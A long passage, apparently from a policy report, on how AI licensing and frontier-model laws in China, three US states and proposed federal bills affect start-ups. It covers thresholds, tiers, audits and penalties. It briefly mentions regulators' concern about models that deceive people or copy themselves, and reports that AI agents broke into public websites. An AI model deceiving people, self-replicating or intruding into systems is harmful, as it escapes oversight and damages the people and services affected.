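Help before approval may be worth more to a small firm. Beijing has four free "service stations" that explain the rules, test models and check applications before submission, according to Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次* (2026). The city plans to let these stations handle registrations too, subject to spot checks. It would assess them partly on the number of products they register, which should speed up decisions but may also make them more lenient.

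### How many services have passed

China approved its first 11 models in August 2023, according to Jiemian's *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*. They included models from the start-up Zhipu as well as from Baidu and SenseTime (TechNode, *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use*, 2024).

The later totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The 2023 figure is the 2024 total minus the 2024 additions.

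| Date | Services with a full filing | Services with a registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not available |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Full filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, rising from 26% of all clearances at the end of 2024 to 43% by October 2026. In September and October 2026, 224 services registered and 133 completed a full filing. Registration, the lighter route, is evidently widely used, though large companies may account for many of the registrations.

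Nobody appears to have published the share of these services that belongs to young firms. The CAC counts services, so a company with five products can appear five times. It also publishes the names of the companies that pass, so a researcher could estimate the share by matching those names with founding dates.

The missing number of refusals is a more serious gap. Without it, rising totals could mean that approval has become easier or just that more companies are applying. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*, compared with 2,200 clearances in more than three years. These figures do not show which explanation is right, because many of those companies probably never planned a public service of their own, and some may have dropped the idea because of the review.

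### What the rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot shows

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, the year the Measures took effect, and have become two of China's best-known developers. Zhipu, which is a few years older, raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) from a share sale in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. Requiring a licence for public services therefore does not always prevent new firms from becoming leading developers. But these firms succeeded, and a start-up that ran out of money during its review would have left little trace.

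The exemption for work not offered to the public probably helped DeepSeek. A developer can train models, publish research and improve its methods without permission, so the review delays only the launch of a Chinese chatbot. A start-up whose only product is a public chatbot gains much less from the exemption. DeepSeek also had the backing of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and could survive delays that would ruin a poorer company.

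Chinese entrants have also faced less foreign competition at home. The Measures let the authorities act against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, and the filing system steers companies towards domestic models. The subsidies and weaker competition may have helped entrants more than the review hindered them. A country that copied the review without the other policies could see fewer new firms.

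The Chinese review also differs from the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues propose, because much of it tests whether a model produces content that the authorities forbid. The 2024 document told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but none of the 31 risks is specifically about any of these. Testing for these dangers could require specialist staff and secure facilities, and might cost a small developer far more than compiling keywords and questions.

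## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

A developer in California, New York or Illinois needs no state approval to release a powerful AI model, whereas a company in China needs approval to open a public chatbot. The three states' laws require developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train, to publish information and report serious incidents. All three states apply their fuller duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that sell very little from those duties.

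### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill that followed, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have updated the list of covered models.

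The maximum penalties rose with the cost of the training compute. If a model caused death or certain other harms, its developer could have owed up to 10% of that cost, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to advise on a better approach, and legislators drew on their report for SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties but keeps the compute threshold, so it still excludes the small, specialised models that were the veto's main example.

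### Why California added a revenue line

In early July 2025, SB 53 placed the same duties on every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A second analysis, published that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this change among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators also dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

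A compute threshold alone ignores what a developer can afford. If compliance cost $5 million a year, as in the first section's example, it would take 5% of revenue from a company earning $100 million and 1% from one earning $500 million. The higher revenue threshold also weakens the incentive to stay below it. A company that grows past $500 million takes on several new duties at once, but they are unlikely to cost enough to make it turn customers away.

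California's code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, now defines revenue as gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates (companies under common control). A start-up that passes $500 million in March therefore stays in the lower tier until January. If a large company buys control of it, the buyer's revenue counts too, but a minority investor's does not.

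The definitions also seem to protect companies that adapt someone else's model. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes a huge open model using little computing power would probably fall outside the definition. In China, the same start-up would need a full filing before offering the model to the public.

### Duties in each tier

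Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Developers can include this information in the technical document they commonly publish with a model, so the extra cost should be small. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

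Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, reduce risks and protect model weights from theft. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

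A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but has hardly any customers falls in the lower tier, even if its models are as powerful as any competitor's. It does not have to send the state summaries of how it assesses the risks of internal use, because only large developers must do so. If it uses a model only internally, it does not have to publish the short report either. The state would mostly learn of a problem through an incident report or a whistleblower. This is a serious gap if a laboratory plans to automate its own research before selling anything.

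### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor on training cost and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's definitions, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

Without the cost floor, more developers may reach the lower tier as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. At half the rental price, the same run costs $69 million. The amended Act covers this cheaper run, which the original Act would have exempted.

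New York's law also differs from California's, according to the amending bill on the New York State Senate website. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts, renewed every two years. This is registration rather than licensing, because the state does not review the model before the developer may proceed. Large developers also pay proportional shares of the cost of the office that administers the Act. The revenue threshold also acts as a fee waiver, since smaller developers pay nothing.

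New York's main penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller developer that hid a serious incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause. The law also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties and start dates in the table below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

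| | SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for fuller duties | Revenue above $500 million for fuller duties | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Lower tier | None | Short report on each release; incidents within 15 days | Short report on each release; incidents within 72 hours | Fewer duties than large developers |
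| Upper tier | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Safety framework and risk summaries | Same as California, plus registration and a share of costs | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |

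The penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. It is also less than the illustrative $5 million compliance cost. However, a developer might commit several violations and would also suffer bad publicity.

The Illinois audit could be harder on a company that has just entered the upper tier. When California's legislators considered audits in 2025, they proposed waiting until 2030 because there were few AI auditors. Illinois requires audits from 2028. If auditors are still scarce then, the largest developers will be able to book them early and pay more, while a newcomer may struggle to find one.

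### What to measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the group Newsom convened after his veto, compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can verify it. It concluded that no single measure suits every purpose, and that governments need a way to replace a measure as well as update its value. The table applies similar tests to the main candidate thresholds.

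| Measure | When a developer knows | Can outsiders check? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | With difficulty | Efficient and distilled models |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | With difficulty | Powerful models that have become cheap to train |
| Revenue | At the end of each year | Easily for listed companies | Rich laboratories with few sales |
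| Research spending | Roughly, when it sets its budget | Partly | Small developers with dangerous models |
| Tested capability | After at least some training | Yes, with access and good tests | Dangers the tests do not detect |

A compute threshold is useful because developers must plan their training compute in advance. However, the Center for Data Innovation, which argues for capability-based definitions, sees no strong technical basis for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. A training threshold also misses efficient models and doesn't count the computing that newer reasoning models do when they answer questions.

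Developers can also manipulate the compute count. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* compares a compute threshold to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. California and New York prevent one kind of splitting by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

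Testing capability directly would answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because the law could then cover a small model if it were dangerous. But a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. This would impose a fixed cost on many start-ups that the current laws do not cover, unless a cheap screening test existed.

Research spending deserves more attention in these laws, because a test based on it would cover well-funded laboratories with few customers. If legislators placed a developer in the upper tier when either its revenue or its yearly research spending exceeded $500 million, a $5 million compliance bill would be at most 1% of such a laboratory's spending, the same share California accepts for a company at the revenue threshold. But companies trying to catch up with the leaders must spend heavily before they earn much, so this test would reach serious challengers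 earlier. Officials would also have to decide which spending counts as AI research.

Some critics would rather regulate how people use AI than regulate models, but that might not help small companies. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) warns that rules on uses can be just as onerous, and advocates of regulating models argue that their approach leaves businesses freer to adopt AI.

### How many models cross the threshold

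When the Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. It also cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would be growth of nearly 90% a year. Leading models now take around 10^27 operations to train, ten times the threshold, according to David Sacks, an investor and former Trump administration adviser, in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

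These projections count models, and one company may train several. New York will publish a list of registered large developers, which should provide a more useful count from 2027. However, the list will leave out lower-tier developers, so it will not show how many start-ups have crossed 10^26.

A threshold could instead rise with the leading models, covering, for example, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. That would keep the number of covered developers small. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Developers would also need to know how much compute their competitors had used to tell whether they were covered. A moving threshold makes more sense if legislators want to study the most advanced models than if they want to control a particular danger.

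### Who reviews the definitions

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. It can only recommend changes, and its first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make.

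An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state attorney general change the definition by regulation from 2027. To protect entrants, it allowed only the legislature to extend the law to poorly resourced developers, or those far behind the leaders, if the attorney general found that they posed a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed the attorney general's power in September 2025. A start-up now has less reason to fear a sudden extension of the law, but it must wait for new legislation if the threshold becomes outdated.

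The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) considers it workable to let agencies update definitions. It acknowledges fears that agencies will expand their own authority or lack the necessary expertise, and proposes regular reviews with fixed procedures and timelines. California has adopted regular reviews, but only the legislature can act on them.

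In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act must report every year from 2028 and may recommend amendments. It can also consider additional reporting requirements on its own authority, so the state could increase developers' duties faster than it could adjust the thresholds. Neither state's definition adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. At 3% inflation, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the upper tier would gradually cover smaller companies.

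Few people can advise on these definitions. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Their expertise is useful to the state, but start-ups are less likely to employ people who know the law this well.

### CalCompute

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster intended partly to widen access to computing power. SB 1047 would have created it too. Cheap computing would reduce one of an AI developer's largest ordinary costs, while fee waivers and lighter duties reduce only the cost of regulation.

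So far the law provides only for a plan, which depends on funding from the legislature. A 14-member consortium must design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report by 1 January 2027. It has four members from universities and research laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from public-interest groups and four technology experts. No seat is reserved for start-ups, so they may have little influence over who gets access.

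The size of the cluster will determine what entrants can do with it. A cluster of 10,000 chips like those in the New York example would need more than nine months to train one model to the 10^26 threshold, even if nobody else used it. CalCompute could therefore help start-ups and academics test models, fine-tune them or train small ones. Helping an entrant reach the top rank would take a far larger public investment.

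### Objections from start-ups and investors

Sacks objects that thresholds meant for leading developers can impose costs on smaller ones and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He was criticising a federal proposal with a threshold of 10^25 operations, but his concern would also apply to a fixed state threshold as training gets cheaper. Supporters of SB 53 replied in a California Legislature analysis that the law applies only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That will become less true as the cost of 10^26 operations falls. The revenue threshold is a better answer, because a start-up with revenue below it has only the lower tier's duties even after crossing the compute threshold.

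According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the Trump administration has argued that differing state rules are especially hard on start-ups. This is one of its reasons for wanting federal law to displace state law. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, replies that the states are moving towards a consensus and that the patchwork is less dire than the administration claims. Hayden has the better case on frontier models, since the three states share the same thresholds. The details still differ, so a small developer needs to know that California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, though it could meet the shorter deadline in both states.

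Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, but some free-market organisations have been more favourable. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation approves of the law's limited scope but asks for a better definition of a frontier model. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for setting no minimum standard for safety frameworks. A company could state that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. This freedom helps entrants because they don't have to copy the leading developers' methods. But the companies with the weakest frameworks may most need a standard, and an Illinois auditor who checks only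 whether a company keeps its own promises could still approve a very weak framework.

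## The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 discussing whether one federal law should replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by what they spend on AI as well as by what they earn. The bill would create licences for the auditors of the largest developers, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model.

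### Three tiers of duties

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. To enter either of the two higher tiers, a developer must meet tests for both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The duties are cumulative, so the largest developers must meet all of them.

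| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; yearly registration and a fee |
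| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |

The lowest tier is close to California's, and most of the release report it requires covers simple facts such as languages and intended uses. The large tier is stricter than California's upper tier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while SB 53 has no such minimum requirements.

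With minimum requirements, an entrant would know how much it has to do to comply. But under the bill, developers are also expected to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices, most of which the leading developers have shaped.

Fines do not vary by tier. The maximum for breaking the transparency and reporting rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Even a small developer that reported an incident ten days late could therefore owe $10 million.

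### Licences for auditors

A very large developer must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, an applicant must prove that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. An IVO loses its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected and it gave no warning.

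Every large developer must hire an ordinary auditor each year to check whether the developer follows its own framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, so two competent IVOs could disagree, and since developers choose their own, they may prefer a lenient one. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which should limit this problem.

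An IVO can recommend corrections but cannot stop a release. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. This power covers every frontier developer, including those in the lowest tier, and is the closest the bill comes to controlling releases. A provisional order expires within 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. A developer could lose the use of a model for 135 days before the first renewal, which would do the most harm to a start-up with only one product. The expiry dates limit that harm, as does the rule that the Secretary must justify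 a provisional order at a hearing. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes the developer prove that its model poses no systemic risk.

Large developers also need a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. As in New York, they file details of their owners and contacts, and officials do not review the model first.

Licensing auditors could itself create an entry problem if only a few firms qualify. Fathom, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects it to create a competitive market for verification. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. The duty to hire an IVO starts no earlier than a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. A shortage of IVOs would mainly affect the largest developers,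 although competition for the same experts could also raise the price of ordinary audits.

### Four invented developers

The four invented developers below have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. California applies a $500 million threshold to revenue in the previous calendar year, while the federal bill uses a 36-month period that moves forward every month.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act tier | California tier |
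|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $12 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large | Upper |
| Challenger | $60 million | $90 million | $2 billion | Large | Lower |
| Efficient seller | $700 million | $1.2 billion | $600 million | Lowest | Upper |
| Research laboratory | None | None | $3 billion | Lowest | Lower |

The challenger would face more duties under the federal bill than in California. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, supporters argue that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators from red tape. It does spare companies with modest research budgets, such as the efficient seller, but not the challenger, which is the kind of company that might one day displace the leader.

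The compliance burden still looks bearable. A developer that only just qualifies as large spends about $333 million a year on average, so the $5 million compliance bill from the first section's example would take 1.5% of its spending. Its revenue could be as low as $17 million a year, in which case the same bill would take 30% of it. Spending is the better guide because investors provide most of such a company's money. The fines are harder to defend. The maximum fine for a late incident report, $10 million, equals 17% of the challenger's revenue last year and less than 0.1% of the leader's.

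The federal bill would reduce the efficient seller's duties. The seller must now publish a safety framework under California's SB 53, but would no longer have to if the federal bill displaced that law.

The research laboratory spends three times the amount required for the large tier but has no revenue, so it falls outside both upper tiers, and would even if it spent $30 billion. It must report serious incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its model, but it needs no safety framework, outside audit or regular summary of risks from internal use. Removing the revenue test would place it in the large tier. If compliance again cost $5 million, that would be about 0.5% of its yearly spending. The exemption therefore saves the laboratory little money and leaves a large gap in oversight.

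Two details in the definitions could also have odd results. Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the thresholds, so a developer just below $1 billion could enter the large tier by testing its models more thoroughly. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but unless Congress corrects it, a rich company could argue that its AI subsidiary belongs in a lower tier.

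### Thresholds that can only rise

At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, decide whether to raise them, and publish the reasons. The aim is to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must consider algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation, and the effect on developers in the upper tiers. The required factors do not include competition or new entry. An increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule appears, and only Congress could lower a threshold.

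There is a good case for this one-way rule. A start-up below the thresholds would know that no official could extend the law to it, and an incumbent could not lobby the Under Secretary to extend it to a smaller rival. Investors could also plan around a fixed lower limit. Cheaper hardware and inflation will bring more companies over the current thresholds, so entrants will mostly need them raised. California's officials can only recommend such changes to the legislature.

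Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If they halve the operations needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 in 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029. From 2027 a developer could build an equally capable model without being a frontier developer, and the Secretary's emergency powers would not apply. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency but forbids lowering the threshold, which greater efficiency may require.

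Supporters could answer that the same capability may become less dangerous as defences improve. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have fixed them. This argument may hold for some cyberattacks but is less convincing for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines can take much longer to prepare.

A mistaken increase would also be hard to reverse, since the Under Secretary has no express power to lower a threshold. Leading developers would have a reason to lobby for increases, particularly in the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds for the top tier. Raising those would exempt some of the richest companies from IVO assessments without helping entrants.

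A compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold but only raise the financial thresholds. Small developers that came under the law would then have to file little more than release and incident reports. The bill would still need lower maximum fines for them.

### Ninety days and no help with costs

Developers that already qualify as large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. A developer that qualifies later would have only 90 days. This difference favours incumbents less than it seems to, because the minimum requirements for frameworks could take 180 days to appear. The first group would then have about six months to work with the final rules, whereas later entrants could study them well before they qualify.

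An entrant gets less warning if the revenue threshold is the last one it crosses. Spending builds up over 36 months, so a developer can see $1 billion coming, but revenue is less predictable. A laboratory that had already spent that much could earn $50 million within weeks of launching its first successful product, and would then have to prepare its framework while dealing with many new customers. It would have to hire an auditor within 90 days, though not finish the audit, and a good auditor may have no free time. A grace period of 180 days would match the notice that the bill gives before a threshold changes.

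The bill contains no fee waiver, but companies in the lowest tier pay nothing. All large developers pay towards the cost of registration, and the bill has no rule for how the Under Secretary should divide that cost. Each developer's share is likely to be modest. If the registry cost $2 million a year and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $200,000.

Audits will probably cost far more, and the bill provides no subsidy, loan or free testing software for them. The Under Secretary may set standard formats for reports, which could save some paperwork. Otherwise, the bill relies on its tiers to protect entrants, and a company that has just become large must pay the full price of an audit.

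### Three years of preemption, or no end date

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan had released that 269-page draft for discussion on 4 June. The draft used the same revenue threshold as the states, $500 million in the previous calendar year. It would have classed the efficient seller in the example as a large developer, but not the challenger, whereas the July bill reverses their positions.

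The two texts also differ on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. These included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The July bill's preemption is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

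The three-year limit applied to the ban on state laws, not to developers' federal duties. If Congress had let the ban lapse, developers would have kept their federal duties and possibly faced state ones too. A start-up with few lawyers might plan for one set of rules in 2027 and have to learn several more in 2030, a change that large companies would find easier to absorb.

The three-year limit would also have given states their powers back if Congress deadlocked. Without an expiry date, the federal rules would stay in place during a deadlock even if they had become too weak. Three years is a short trial, however. Under the July bill's timetable, the main duties for large developers begin a year after enactment, so legislators would have had at most two years of results before deciding on renewal.

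Safety groups opposed even temporary preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake" and would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His objection is stronger against the July bill. Its ban on state incident-reporting rules protects AI developers of every size, so a state could not require reports from a developer whose efficient model fell below 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could not require them either. State rules on transparency and audits for such models might survive, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

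The FRONTIER Act combines a federal threshold that can only rise with permanent preemption of state law. Each would be easier to accept without the other, because either states or federal officials could then fill the gaps. Restoring the June draft's time limit would give Congress a fixed date by which to review both.

### Duties of care and tests before release

Senators have discussed giving the government more direct power over AI releases. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* in September that a draft would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block certain models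 it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The draft would cover only the most capable models, which now belong to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most entrants would therefore be exempt at first. A company that caught up with the leaders would lose the exemption whatever its size, unless the final text also included a financial threshold.

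Under the proposed duty of care described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This flexible standard should suit a developer with an unusual method. But a small company would have to guess what officials and judges consider reasonable, and those officials and judges may base their view on what the largest developers do. Published minimum requirements, as in the FRONTIER Act, would give the small company more certainty.

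More than a dozen safety, consumer and other groups pressed for stricter terms in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter does not discuss small developers. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first two requests and rejects the third.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in the Senate in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to licensing. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The threshold has no revenue or spending test, so all four invented developers would have to submit their models, including the laboratory that falls outside the FRONTIER Act's upper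 tiers.

Government testers could save a small developer the price of a private audit, and they would examine its model as carefully as a large company's. The main drawback would be delay, especially if the programme had few staff. Giving first-time applicants priority or setting a deadline for finishing the tests would help without exempting any model from testing.

### Where the proposals stand

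None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists referral to two House committees on 23 July as the bill's only action. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill that month, after AI agents had broken into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action before the November election, while President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, Trump and leading AI executives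 instead signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety.

The Senate talks had stalled by the same day. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. The committee's top Democrat has released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

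| Proposal | Main condition for large developers | State laws | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Published safety framework | Preempted for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest | Preempted in three areas, with no end date | In two House committees since July 2026 |
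| Senate draft | Duty of care; government could block a release | Overridden | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing before release | Not its main subject | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Small AI companies may have more say in the next round of bills, because Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and Republican Russell Fry are founding a House caucus to bring them into AI policymaking.

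## What leading AI firms have asked lawmakers for since 2023

Critics of AI licensing often claim that the leading companies back strict safety rules to keep out competitors. The claim applies Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with the companies as the bootleggers. It can now be tested against the companies' testimony, letters to legislators and election spending since 2023.

### What the claim predicts

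If leading firms want safety rules as a barrier to competitors, they will probably support binding rules even when a bill has a real chance of passing. They will probably also prefer low thresholds, or none, so that the rules cover smaller rivals, and oppose exemptions for those rivals.

Exemptions matter because, in Salop and Scheffman's formula, exempting small firms means that their costs do not rise (ΔMC is zero), so any cost to the leader is a loss. However, a leader gives up little by exempting a ten-person start-up that takes none of its customers. Its attitude to a close competitor is better evidence of its motives.

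A general call for regulation commits a company to almost nothing when no bill exists. A letter about a bill that a governor may sign next month is better evidence of what the company wants, and so is a lobbying paper that it did not expect the public to read.

### Licensing proposals in 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Asked where to draw the line, he said computing power was the easiest thing to measure, but he would prefer a test of capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents.

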